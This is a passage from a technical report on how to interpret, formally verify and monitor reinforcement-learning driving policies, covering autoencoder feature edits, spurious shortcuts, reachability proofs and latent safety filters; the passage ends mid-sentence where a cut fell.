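Keeping only the larger effects gives a *circuit*, a map of which features influence which outputs. In this circuit, a group of features that activate when a vehicle is ahead influences every head. Most of these links make sense, since a vehicle ahead limits progress and creates a risk of collision. When the researchers repeated the analysis on paths that would probably hit the vehicle, the influence on the collision heads was much stronger, as it should be.

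The link from feature 58 to the traffic-light head is more worrying. This feature activates for a vehicle close ahead, and Motzkus and Bernhard attribute its influence to a correlation in the data, where cars often queue at lights. A planner whose traffic-light output depends partly on the car ahead could make a mistake when it is first in the queue or when the car ahead runs a red light.

The replacement test shows that the head's output depends on the feature, but the formula takes the absolute value, so it gives only the size of the effect, not its direction. The feature may also encode more than a vehicle, such as the whole appearance of a queue at a junction. A direct test would compare scenes with a red light and no car ahead to scenes with a green light and a car ahead. The 2020 agent would be a good subject for this test, because its reward does not depend on traffic lights but the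 traffic around it stops at red.

In the clearest negative result, removing the image from iPad's rear camera did not change the feature activations, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. The planner therefore appears unable to use the rear image to react to a vehicle approaching from behind. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other planners trained on NAVSIM data may also ignore the rear camera.

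### Three features switched off

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. Setting all three to zero had the following effects:

| Measure | With autoencoder | Three features at zero |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
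| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Sufficient time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The new score is also 0.069 above that of the original planner without an autoencoder, a large gain for a change that requires no retraining. The car drove more cautiously and made somewhat less progress, as the example paths confirm.

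The result's implications for concepts are less clear. The researchers selected the three features for their effect on the score, rather than naming a traffic concept that the features represent and predicting what would happen without it. The traffic-light score was already close to its maximum, so the test also could not show whether the link between "car ahead" and traffic lights does any harm.

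The study omits two comparisons that would help. One is to switch off 100 random sets of three live features and count how many raise the score as much. The other is to leave the features on and add a speed penalty, tuned so that the car loses the same amount of progress. If the penalty also gives an EPDMS near 0.59, the gain comes from caution in general, and switching off the three features is one way to produce it.

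### Shortcuts in driving planners

The traffic-light link is an example of a *spurious* dependence, in which the planner responds to something that accompanied the right action in the training data but is not a reason for it. In a well-known case, a brake indicator is visible to the network. The indicator is on whenever the driver brakes in the recorded drives, so a policy that imitates the driver can learn to brake when it is on. When the policy drives by itself, the indicator does not come on until the policy brakes, so it cannot serve as the cue to start braking.

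Reinforcement learning should discourage this mistake, because a car that waits for its own brake light before braking will crash in training. But it does not discourage a shortcut that works everywhere in the training town. If pedestrians step out only from behind vans, a policy that brakes for every van collects nearly the same reward as one that responds to pedestrians.

*PlanT 2.0* shows how specific such shortcuts can be. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz trained a planner in CARLA to imitate a rule-based driver. Its input is a list of objects with exact positions, so they could move or delete an object without leaving traces in an image. They found the following:

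- The planner swerved around roadworks even after they had moved the roadworks to the opposite lane. When they removed the cones but left the main warning sign standing in the lane, the planned path went straight into it.
- With oncoming traffic blocking an overtaking manoeuvre, the planner waited. When they turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees, it planned to drive at normal speed despite the traffic. The rule-based driver turned out only when the road was free, so the car's own angle had become a sign that it was safe to go.
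- In a scenario where a parked car pulls out, the planner slowed down before the other car moved. At distances below 6 metres, it planned to drive at 36 km/h, into the car.

CARLA arranges the parked cars in that last scenario in a recognisable way, and Gerstenecker and colleagues saw similar anticipation in other scenarios with parked vehicles. Think2Drive's policy might have learned to recognise the arrangement, which casts some doubt on its 98% success with pedestrians who emerge from behind a parked vehicle. An engineer could test this by leaving the parked cars in place and removing the pedestrian.

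For planners with too many objects to check by hand, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, automate the search. They remove one detected object at a time and measure how far the planned path moves. They compare this influence with a physical estimate of whether the object could matter, based on its type, its time to collision and its overlap with the car's path. Leaving out a term for variation between environments, the score is

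$$\text{suspicion} = \tilde I\,(1-\rho),$$

where $\tilde I$ is the object's influence relative to the most influential object and $\rho$ its physical relevance, both between 0 and 1. A roadside object with an influence of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.05 gets a score of 0.76.

In SparseDrive, a planner trained on recorded drives, physically relevant road users had on average 9.5 times as much influence on the planned path as irrelevant ones. But in some frames, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the path as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the suspicious road users changed the usual open-loop measures by less than 0.1 metres, so those measures would not have revealed the problem.

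The physical estimate does not account for people hidden from view at the junction. A van parked beside the car's path is stationary and will not collide with anything, so its relevance is close to zero. But slowing down beside the van is sensible if someone may be standing behind it. The method would flag this caution as spurious, and suppressing the van would remove the caution.

*CausalVAD* (2026) does the extra work of retraining the planner to reduce its dependence on such correlations. The retrained planner would need the same tests, because retraining does not show what it responds to.

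### The objection that edits create unfamiliar inputs

A network learns to handle the activations that occur in training. An edit can produce activations unlike those, and the car's reaction may not show how it normally drives. The risk grows with the size of the edit. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes steering as fixing a feature at a large value while the model runs.

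Changes to the scene can have the same problem. Jeon and colleagues randomly removed other vehicles from 10,000 recorded scenes. When all the other vehicles were removed, the policies left the road more often and made less progress, although an empty road should be easier. They conclude that the policies relied partly on the other vehicles in a spurious way. But almost all the training scenes contained several vehicles, so the policies may instead have been unprepared for an empty road. The effect shrank as the training data grew, which fits either explanation.

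The latent state has memory, so if an engineer deletes a pedestrian from a single frame, the previous latent state still records the pedestrian and the encoder receives contradictory information. Rerunning the drive without the pedestrian, from a moment before they came into view, avoids this. An edit to $z_t$ in a DreamerV3-type agent must also keep each variable at one of its 32 values. Adding a fraction of a direction to $z_t$ creates a state that can never occur in normal driving.

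Engineers can best answer this objection by using values that do occur. For example, an engineer can run two simulated drives that differ only in the pedestrian and copy the pedestrian feature's value from one to the other. Switching a feature off also often gives it a value that occurs. In the autoencoder that Motzkus and Bernhard used, only 64 of the 256 features can be active at once, so the average feature is at zero at least three quarters of the time. However, a normal value for one feature may still create a new combination of features, such as an active pedestrian feature in a motorway scene.

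Random edits of the same size partly test whether the car brakes only because the edited latent state is unfamiliar. If it does, many of the random edits should make it brake too. If the agent has a mask decoder, the engineer can also decode the edited state. If the pedestrian disappears from the mask and the rest of the street stays the same, the edit probably changed only the pedestrian. If the road layout changes as well, the engineer can't tell which change affected the driving.

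The objection also matters less when the question is whether the car is safe, because a car that leaves an empty road has a fault whatever the cause. An engineer still needs to know the cause to fix the fault or predict where else it will appear.

### What would count as a strong result

Before running any edits, the engineer needs to record which feature to change, by how much, in which scenes, and how large an effect would count as success, or the test won't be convincing. A search through hundreds of features, strengths and scenes will almost certainly turn up a few impressive cases by chance.

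The choice of test cases must also be independent of the repair being tested. Guo and colleagues show why with a stability test, which removes irrelevant objects and checks that the planned path stays the same. Their repair uses a physical estimate to decide which objects to hide from the planner. If the test uses the same estimate to choose which objects to remove, the planner already doesn't receive them, so removing them changes nothing. The repaired planner then scores a perfect 1.00, whether or not the estimate is right. They therefore added a test on artificial scenes in which they had decided themselves which objects matter.

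The edits should run in closed loop for the whole approach to the crossing. A policy that brakes slightly late can correct this in the next frame, so an edit with a large effect on one planned path might hardly change the drive. Errors can also build up, as they did when the robot arm got stuck. Of the feature-editing studies described here, only the one by Jin and colleagues used both closed-loop runs and a comparison with random live features, and it was on robot arms. Jeon and colleagues edited a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but they only read its new plan with a probe and did not have the car drive it.

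The effect should also hold in towns not used to train the policy or choose the features. Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner had a normalised driving score of 28.6 on CARLA's official validation routes when its training data included the test town, and 13.4 when it did not. They note that the second version also trained on less varied data, which may explain part of the drop. A feature that controls braking for pedestrians in a town used for training may similarly depend on that town's streets.

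Finally, the engineer has to measure what else the edit changes. Jin and colleagues found that editing a single feature could alter how a robot moved without changing whether it completed the task, so measuring only the success rate would have missed the effect. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure such effects only after an edit, and investigates whether simple statistics of a feature can predict them in language models. For the pedestrian feature, the most useful check is to raise it on an empty road with no van. If the car brakes as hard there as it does for cyclists, parked cars and red lights, the feature may only be a general command to slow down. To show that the policy uses the pedestrian's position, the engineer would have to move the pedestrian in the latent state from the kerb to the far pavement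 and find that the car stops braking.

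## Proving properties of the policy

A policy that brakes for a pedestrian in 500 edited scenes may still fail to brake in the next one. Formal verification aims to prove that no such failure occurs for any input in a given set, which is usually infinite.

### What to state before proving anything

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the basic problem in terms of the trained network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier has to show that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output.

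If a policy receives exact distances and speeds, the input set can be a lower and an upper limit for each number. For example, it could cover a pedestrian in the lane 5 to 15 metres ahead and the car moving at 4 to 8 metres per second. The forbidden outputs could be all brake commands below half strength.

This property concerns one decision, but "the car never hits a pedestrian" concerns many decisions in a row. Proving it also requires a model of how the car responds to its controls and how other people move, with limits on what those people can do. At 8 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 5.3 metres to stop. If the model allows a pedestrian to step out from behind the van when the car is 4 metres away, only a policy that has already slowed down beside the van can satisfy the property.

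When the input is a camera image, even the input set is hard to define. For "brakes for every pedestrian", the set would have to contain every combination of 12,288 colour values that shows a pedestrian, in any clothing, light and weather, and no others. Nobody has a formula for that set. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, face the same difficulty in defining "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, write that there is no established way to model the range of images a system might meet.

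Verifiers can handle a simpler set, which contains one recorded image and all images that differ from it by at most, say, 0.03 in each colour value. This set represents slight sensor noise. But when a pedestrian in a dark coat takes a step, some pixels may change from 0.7 to 0.2, which puts the next frame outside the set. Katz, Corso and colleagues make the same objection in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), citing changes in lighting and skid marks.

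### Bounding the output of a small network

Most verifiers start from limits on the input and work out limits on the output, one layer at a time. Take a network with one input $z$ and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-z), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2,$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes $y = |z|$. The task is to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 when $z$ lies in $[-1, 1]$.

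The simplest method bounds each unit separately. Both $z$ and $-z$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in $[0, 1]$, and their sum $y$ lies in $[0, 2]$. This bound is too loose to prove the property, although the true range of $y$ is only $[0, 1]$. The method ignores that both units depend on the same input, so it allows $y = 2$, which would require $z$ to be 1 and $-1$ at the same time.

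Splitting the input at 0 fixes this. On $[-1, 0]$, $h_1$ is always 0 and $h_2$ lies in $[0, 1]$, so $y$ lies in $[0, 1]$. On $[0, 1]$, $h_2$ is always 0 and $h_1$ lies in $[0, 1]$, so $y$ again lies in $[0, 1]$. The two halves cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 1 and the property holds. Repeated splitting of this kind is called *branch and bound*.

A better bound can also make the split unnecessary. On $[-1, 1]$, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line between its end points, which gives

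$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{1+z}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) \le \frac{1-z}{2}.$$

Adding the two gives $y \le 1$, because $z$ cancels. *Linear relaxation* keeps such straight-line bounds in terms of the input, so it retains some of the dependence between units. Two of the studies below use the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with splitting.

All these bounds are *sound*, meaning that the true range always lies inside the computed one. A proof can fail simply because the bounds are too loose, so a failed proof is not evidence of a fault. To show a fault, a verifier must find an input for which the network produces a forbidden output. Some verifiers search for such inputs directly, which makes them useful for debugging.

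### How the cost grows

A ReLU unit whose input can have either sign behaves in one of two ways. With $n$ such units there can be up to $2^n$ cases, which is about a million for 20 units and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 64. Marzari and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network.

Splitting the inputs can take a lot of computation too. Halving the range of each of two inputs gives four boxes to check. Halving the range of each of the 288 numbers in the 2020 agent's latent state would give $2^{288}$, or about $5 \times 10^{86}$. Verifiers rarely need to check all of these because they split only where the bounds are too loose. But in deep networks the bounds loosen quickly, because each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's overestimate.

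In one example from the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find every input for which a small aircraft collision-avoidance network chooses an unsafe action. An approximate method found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds.

### A latent region as the input set

A region in a space of eight numbers is much easier to describe than a set of images. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses this fact in a five-step method called SEVIN. The controllers it verifies steer directly from camera images, and the latent space exists only for the proof.

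1. CARLA's autopilot drives around a track, and the software stores each camera image with the steering command. It shrinks the images to 80 by 64 grey pixels and keeps mainly the lane markings.
2. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each image to eight numbers and redraw it.
3. The software labels each latent point with its steering command and collects the points for one range of commands, such as 0.1 to 0.4. It keeps those within two standard deviations of their average.
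4. It draws the smallest *convex polytope* around these points, a shape with flat sides and no dents, and can enlarge it slightly to include borderline cases.
5. It joins the decoder $D$ to the controller $F$. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, then bounds the steering $F(D(z))$ for every $z$ in the polytope and checks that it stays in the required range.

Parameshwaran and Wang tested two controllers, a steering network called NvidiaNet and the standard image network ResNet18. Both learned from the autopilot's recorded commands, so neither is a reinforcement learning policy. Both satisfied all five properties:

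| Steering label of the region | Required steering | Time, NvidiaNet | Time, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | at most 0 | 0.42 s | 0.63 s |
| positive | at least 0 | 0.44 s | 0.70 s |
| −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.4 to −0.1 | 0.41 s | 0.68 s |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.37 s | 0.57 s |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.64 s | 0.82 s |

Parameshwaran and Wang then trained new autoencoders on images with altered brightness or added motion blur and repeated the proofs at several strengths. According to their results table, 45 of these 50 proofs succeeded. Three of the failures were for NvidiaNet, and the other two were for ResNet18, both when brightness varied between 50% and 150% of the original. Four of the five failures concerned steering between 0.1 and 0.4. They count a property as failed whenever the verifier does not prove it, so loose bounds may account for some of the failures.

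For comparison, they ran the verifier directly on pixels, with limits on each of the 5,120 values. Verifying the two sign properties this way took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds, 7 to 11 times as long as with the latent regions. However, the two methods cover different sets of images, so they don't prove the same statement.

### What the SEVIN proofs leave open

The verifier covers every image that the decoder can generate from the polytope. This does not guarantee that it covers the real images with the same label, although Parameshwaran and Wang treat the two as equivalent. The decoder turns eight numbers into 5,120 pixel values, so its images form an eight-dimensional surface in pixel space, and a camera image will almost never lie exactly on it. They therefore assume that the controller steers nearly the same for an image and its reconstruction, and aim for a difference of about 1%. An engineer can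 measure this difference on stored images, but the proof requires it to stay small on unseen images as well.

The proof also assumes that a polytope's label fits every point in it. A polytope contains all the points between its corners, and the software never checks what images those points decode to. Suppose, in a latent space of two numbers, that images of a gentle right-hand bend lie at $(-1, 0)$ in shade and at $(1, 0)$ in sunshine. A polytope with both points as corners also contains $(0, 0)$. If that point decodes to a straight road, the property requires the car to turn right on a straight road. A controller that correctly drives straight there will fail the test, and a successful proof would show that the controller turns when it shouldn't.

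The source of the labels is also unclear. The description of the data refers to the autopilot's recorded steering, but the formula for the polytopes selects images by the controller's own output. If the labels come from the controller, a successful proof would show that it behaves consistently across a region, not that it steers correctly.

The same method could be simpler for a latent-space policy. The 2020 agent's policy already takes the latent state as input, so a verifier could bound the policy's output over a region labelled "pedestrian ahead" without a decoder, though the proof would not cover the encoder.

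The agent draws its actions at random from a distribution that gives every possible command a nonzero probability, so a property such as "always brakes" is false for almost any such policy. An engineer would have to prove the property for the mean action and have the finished car use that action.

The agent's latent state also depends on the previous one, so only some combinations of its 288 numbers can occur on a real drive. Marzari and colleagues list policies with memory as an open problem for this reason. A simple box around the observed latent states will include many states that no drive could produce, and any one of them may make the proof fail.

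### Replacing the camera with an image generator

SEVIN checks one steering decision at a time. Proving something about a whole drive requires knowing which image the car will receive after each movement. Katz and colleagues train a network, called a *generator*, to produce the wing camera's image for an aircraft on a runway. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent numbers for everything else that may vary. The generator and the controller together form a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

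They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering commands that any generated image could cause. Equations for the aircraft's motion then gave the cells it could reach next. Repeating this gives a *reachable set* for each moment, a region certain to contain every position and heading the aircraft could have. If no reachable set touches the area beyond the runway edge, the aircraft stays on the runway.

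The aircraft was guaranteed to settle near the centre line within 16 seconds if it started within 10 metres of the line and 10 degrees of the right heading. The guarantee holds for 8-by-16-pixel images produced by a generator trained on 200 metres of one runway.

The choice of generator determines what such a proof covers. Katz and colleagues trained one generator that produced only images of the stretches between the painted dashes of the centre line. A proof using it would be mathematically correct but would not cover any view with a dash. To detect such gaps, they computed how far each of the 10,000 training images was from the nearest image the generator could produce, and chose a generator with smaller distances. They also narrowed the range of the latent numbers from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], because images near the original limits often had visible flaws.

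### Proofs about emergency braking

Cai and colleagues applied the method to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The generator produces the camera image from the distance and four latent numbers, and the controller sets the brake. The researchers divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. In 3,463 of these cells, simulations produced a collision, often because the car was too close and too fast to stop.

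When the verifier advanced one control step at a time, it could not prove any cell safe, even at 60 metres from the stopped vehicle and almost no speed. This happens because the method rounds the reachable set up to whole cells. Each cell is 60 centimetres long, and a car in the slowest row moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a step of 0.05 seconds. If the car starts at the edge of its cell nearest the stopped vehicle, it crosses into the next cell, and the method then counts that whole cell as reachable, including the edge nearest the vehicle. After about 100 steps, or five seconds, the reachable set has advanced 60 metres and touches the stopped vehicle, although the car could have moved at most 1.5 metres.

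Cai and colleagues reduced the rounding by joining several steps into one large network. The verifier proved 384 cells safe with two steps and 2,669 with three, which left 3,868 undecided. Joining more steps made the network too large to analyse in a practical time.

They also let the controller act less often, so that the car moved further in each step. At 5 decisions per second instead of 20, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, while the number of cells with simulated collisions rose by 4.4%. A team under pressure to produce proofs might accept a slightly worse policy because it is much easier to verify, without noticing the increase in collisions.

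In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to this report's subject, because they trained their image-based controllers by reinforcement learning. One of these controllers brakes for a stopped car in CARLA, using 96-by-96-pixel greyscale images. Their image generator has no latent variables and produces exactly one image for each combination of distance and speed. Its training also penalises any difference between the controller's actions on real and generated images.

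In the braking test, the car starts 6 to 8 metres away at 6 to 6.4 metres per second. It must not collide within two seconds, and must end up at most 3.5 metres from the other car. Geng and colleagues compared four ways of bounding the network, on ten small sets of starting conditions. The width in the table is the uncertainty that remains in the safety margin:

| Bounding method | Average width | Average time per set |
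|---|---|---|
| Simple intervals (IBP) | 1.96 m | 0.13 s |
| Linear relaxation (LiRPA) | 0.62 m | 1.85 s |
| Backward linear relaxation (CROWN) | 0.23 m | 98 s |
| Star sets (StarV) | 0.21 m | 149 s |

Simple intervals gave $[0, 2]$ for the small network above. Under LiRPA, the generator and controller caused 78% of the excess width on average, and the equations of motion caused the rest.

Geng and colleagues chose LiRPA because covering all the starting conditions takes thousands of verifier calls. They split the conditions into smaller and smaller sets, and also varied the strength of the brakes and the car's natural deceleration, for a total of four uncertain quantities. After 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, 55.55% of the starting conditions were still undecided, compared with 61% to 96% for the other splitting rules they tried. The remaining 44% includes conditions where the verifier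 proved that the car violates the property, so the share proved safe may be smaller.

Leaving out the latent numbers made the bounds much tighter. Over four control tasks, the computed safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the older kind of generator. Geng and colleagues argue that the latent numbers have no physical meaning and make the verifier cover images that the camera would never produce. This is a fair criticism, but only the latent numbers could represent variation in weather, light or the look of the other car. Without them, the generator produces one image per distance and speed, so the proof covers none of that variation.

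### The largest systems so far

Marzari and colleagues present benchmark comparisons in which the reinforcement learning policies are small, fully connected networks that avoid aircraft collisions, balance a pole on a cart, land a simple spacecraft or bring an aircraft into formation. The tests check whether sensor noise can change a single decision. No standard benchmark exists for behaviour over many steps.

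*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar assessment for robots. Researchers have mostly demonstrated reachable-set propagation on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars, and the method needs an accurate model of the system. Transformers and diffusion models, which many recent driving systems use, are still largely beyond the available tools.

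Some verified networks are larger, such as ResNet18. Another is the braking system analysed by Cai and colleagues, whose generator and controller together have 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers. These proofs were feasible partly because there were few inputs: eight latent numbers for ResNet18, and distance, speed and four latent numbers for the braking system.

Nobody appears to have proved that an urban driving policy trained by reinforcement learning moves safely in traffic when its input is real camera images. The braking controller of Geng and colleagues comes closest, but it drives in a straight line towards one stationary car, doesn't steer and has no memory.

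A Dreamer-type agent has a learned model of traffic, so a verifier could in principle follow the model's reachable latent states from step to step. But in DreamerV3, $z_t$ alone can take $32^{32}$ values, about $10^{48}$, and the memory $h_t$ varies continuously. Even a successful proof would cover only the events that the world model can generate.

### Assumptions that would carry a proof over to real images

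A generator-based proof would extend to real images if the controller's action on any real image were known to differ from its action on the corresponding generated image by at most some $\varepsilon$, because the verifier could then widen the range of actions by $\varepsilon$ at every step. In the braking test of Geng and colleagues, the average difference was 0.025 on a brake scale from 0 to 1, which changes the deceleration by about 0.25 metres per second squared with the strongest brakes they considered. But the proof requires a bound on the largest difference over all real images, which no sample can establish. Geng and colleagues state that their proofs hold only for the simulated loop with the generator, and they leave a statistical bound on the difference to future work.

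Exact camera geometry can sometimes replace the learned generator, for example for runway or lane markings. Cai et al. and Geng et al. both consider this approach unsuitable for complex scenes. Even with perfect images, a proof about a drive would have to assume that other road users stay within the limits of the traffic model.

For a policy that takes the latent state as input, the missing assumption is that the encoder places every scene with a pedestrian in the region $R$ labelled "pedestrian ahead". If a verifier has proved that the policy brakes everywhere in $R$, then

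$$P(\text{brakes} \mid \text{pedestrian}) \;\ge\; P(z \in R \mid \text{pedestrian}).$$

The right-hand side is the encoder's recall for this region, which an engineer can estimate from test drives but not prove. Suppose it matched the invented figures for decoded masks, 98% for nearby pedestrians in plain view and 20% for those mostly hidden. The proof would then guarantee braking for at least 98% of the first group but only 20% of the second, which includes the pedestrian behind the van. Enlarging $R$ would include more hidden pedestrians, but also more vans with nobody behind them, and the policy would have to brake for those too for the proof to hold.

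## Monitoring and overriding the policy while it drives

A check that runs in the car only has to consider the current state and the action the policy has just proposed, whereas a proof has to cover every latent state in a region, including many that no drive will produce. One such check is a latent safety filter, which uses a world model to predict where the action leads and replaces the action if taking it would leave the car unable to avoid a failure.

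*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced this kind of filter. The filter adapts *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory for computing the states from which a machine will fail no matter what it does.

### From a failure classifier to a safety value

The first part of the filter is a *failure classifier* $\ell(z)$, a small network trained on observations that people or a simulator have labelled as safe or failed. It learns to output a positive number for a safe latent state and a negative one for a failure. It can't prevent a crash on its own, because its output turns negative only once the car has hit something.

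The second part, the *safety value*, covers what happens next:

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The maximum picks the best available action, and the minimum keeps the worst moment along the way. $V(z)$ is therefore the lowest classifier output the car will reach if it does everything it can to avoid failure from now on. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. In an ordinary reward sum, many good moments can make up for a crash, but here they can't.

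Latent states have too many dimensions for an exact solution, so Nakamura and colleagues learn $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model. For their simulated car, each imagined drive starts from a stored observation and lasts 25 steps, which keeps the predictions close to the training data. The same training produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest $V$. The equation used in training includes a discount $\gamma$:

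$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma\,\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\}.$$

The discount makes the repeated updates converge to a single solution, but it also delays the warning. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 until an unavoidable crash and −1 from then on. The equation gives $V = 1 - 2\gamma^k$ at $k$ steps before the crash. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten steps per second, $V$ turns negative only 0.6 seconds before the crash. A car at 8 metres per second needs 1.3 seconds to stop, so the filter would act too late for braking to prevent the crash. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $V$ turns negative 6.8 seconds ahead.

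While the car drives, the filter applies this rule at every step:

$$a = \begin{cases} \text{the policy's action} & \text{if } V(z') > \epsilon,\\ \text{the fallback action} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In theory $\epsilon$ can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.4 in their robot-arm tests to allow for numerical errors and delays.

### One braking decision

Suppose the pedestrian has stepped out from behind the van and is standing in the lane 9 metres ahead. The car is moving at 8 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The filter checks one action every 0.4 seconds. For simplicity, let $\ell$ be the gap to the pedestrian in metres and $\epsilon$ be 0.5 metres, although a learned classifier's output has no unit.

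The policy proposes to hold its speed. The world model predicts that this will shrink the gap to 5.8 metres. From there, the best the car can do is to brake hard:

| Time after the proposed step | Speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 m/s | 5.80 m |
| 0.4 s | 5.6 m/s | 3.08 m |
| 0.8 s | 3.2 m/s | 1.32 m |
| 1.2 s | 0.8 m/s | 0.52 m |
| 1.33 s | 0 m/s | 0.47 m |

The smallest gap is 0.47 metres, so $V(z') = 0.47$. This is below the threshold, so the filter brakes now instead of 0.4 seconds later. The car stops 3.67 metres short of the pedestrian. At the previous check, with the pedestrian 12.2 metres away, $V(z')$ was 3.67 and the filter let the policy keep driving.

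The classifier alone would not have been enough. At 8 metres per second, the car needs 5.33 metres to stop, so with a gap of 5 metres, $V$ is −0.33. But $\ell$ is 5, which looks safe.

### The same decision with a wrong prediction

Now suppose the world model wrongly predicts a clear road after the proposed step, with the nearest obstacle 30 metres away. $V(z')$ is then about 24.7, and the filter accepts the action. After 0.4 seconds the real gap is 5.8 metres. If the next prediction is correct, the filter brakes and the car stops 47 centimetres from the pedestrian. If the prediction is wrong again, the gap shrinks to 2.6 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at 5.7 metres per second even under full braking.

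A second error is likely because the same model receives nearly the same input. The safety value $V$ may also be wrong, since it was learned in that model. If pedestrians tend to vanish in imagined drives, $V$ will be too high for states with a pedestrian in the lane, even when the prediction for the next step is right. Taking the maximum over actions makes the overestimate worse, because it favours actions whose results the model overestimates, just as policy training does.

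### Tests on a toy car and on robot arms

None of the latent-filter studies described here tested a filter in traffic. The closest test to driving used a simulated toy car that moves at a constant 1 metre per second and can only steer. The car has to avoid one round obstacle, using an image of the scene and its own heading.

This problem is small enough to solve exactly, so Nakamura and colleagues could check their filter against the correct answer. The filter correctly classified 97.6% of states as safe or doomed, compared with 98.0% for a version that received exact positions. The fallback policy avoided a crash from 240 of the 250 starting points where one was avoidable, and the version with exact positions did so from 246. When the training drives contained no right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could have saved the car.

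The other tests used robot arms. A simulated arm had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, and the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 attempts. When a real arm lifted an open bag of sweets using a deliberately weak policy, the filter reduced spills from 11 of 15 attempts to 4. It worked on bags of the same sweets in other colours, but failed on two of three bags of another brand, which were stiffer. The image encoder probably produced similar representations for all the bags, while the world model had no data on how the new ones would move. A car with worn brakes would pose the same problem, because it looks like one with good brakes but takes longer to stop.

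Nakamura and colleagues state that the filter can only prevent failures that the world model can predict, so the training data must include some failures. They give no formal guarantee for the complete system. The filter also covers only the kinds of failure labelled in training. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) relax this last limit in *AnySafe* by letting a user supply an image of the situation to avoid. They tested the idea on a similar toy car and a real robot arm.

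### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how badly a world model can fail outside its training data. A toy car had to avoid a rectangular zone that it never entered in the training drives. When an imagined drive reached the zone, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere in a single step. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat driving into the zone as harmless.

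Their method, UNISafe, measures the disagreement $u$ among several networks that predict the next latent state, much as InDRiVE does for its curiosity reward. It then treats strong disagreement as a failure by replacing the classifier's output with

$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(u_{\max} - u)\big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The second term turns negative when $u$ exceeds the limit $u_{\max}$, which Seo and colleagues set using held-out drives so that familiar situations rarely exceed it. The measure is designed to ignore ordinary chance. If all the networks give the pedestrian a 10% probability of stepping out, they agree, although the outcome is uncertain.

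In 1,000 attempts by a simulated robot arm to pull a block out of a stack, failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with the basic filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe intervened more often. It overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the basic filter, and 8% of attempts ran out of time, compared with 1%. A filter with a cruder measure of uncertainty, which did not separate chance from lack of data, reduced failures to 18% but left 28% of attempts unfinished. On city streets, where unusual scenes are common, a filter like UNISafe might often stop the car unnecessarily.

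### Learning from predictions that turned out wrong

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone to the toy-car test, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement measure stayed below its limit until the car hit the obstacle. Another existing method, which checks whether the safety value is consistent with its own training target, didn't react in time either, because the value and the target came from the same wrong model.

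Cao and Bansal instead use an error that the car can observe. At each step, they compare the latent state that the world model predicted, $\hat z_t$, with the one that the encoder infers once the new image arrives, $z_t$. Recent errors set a radius $q$, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction:

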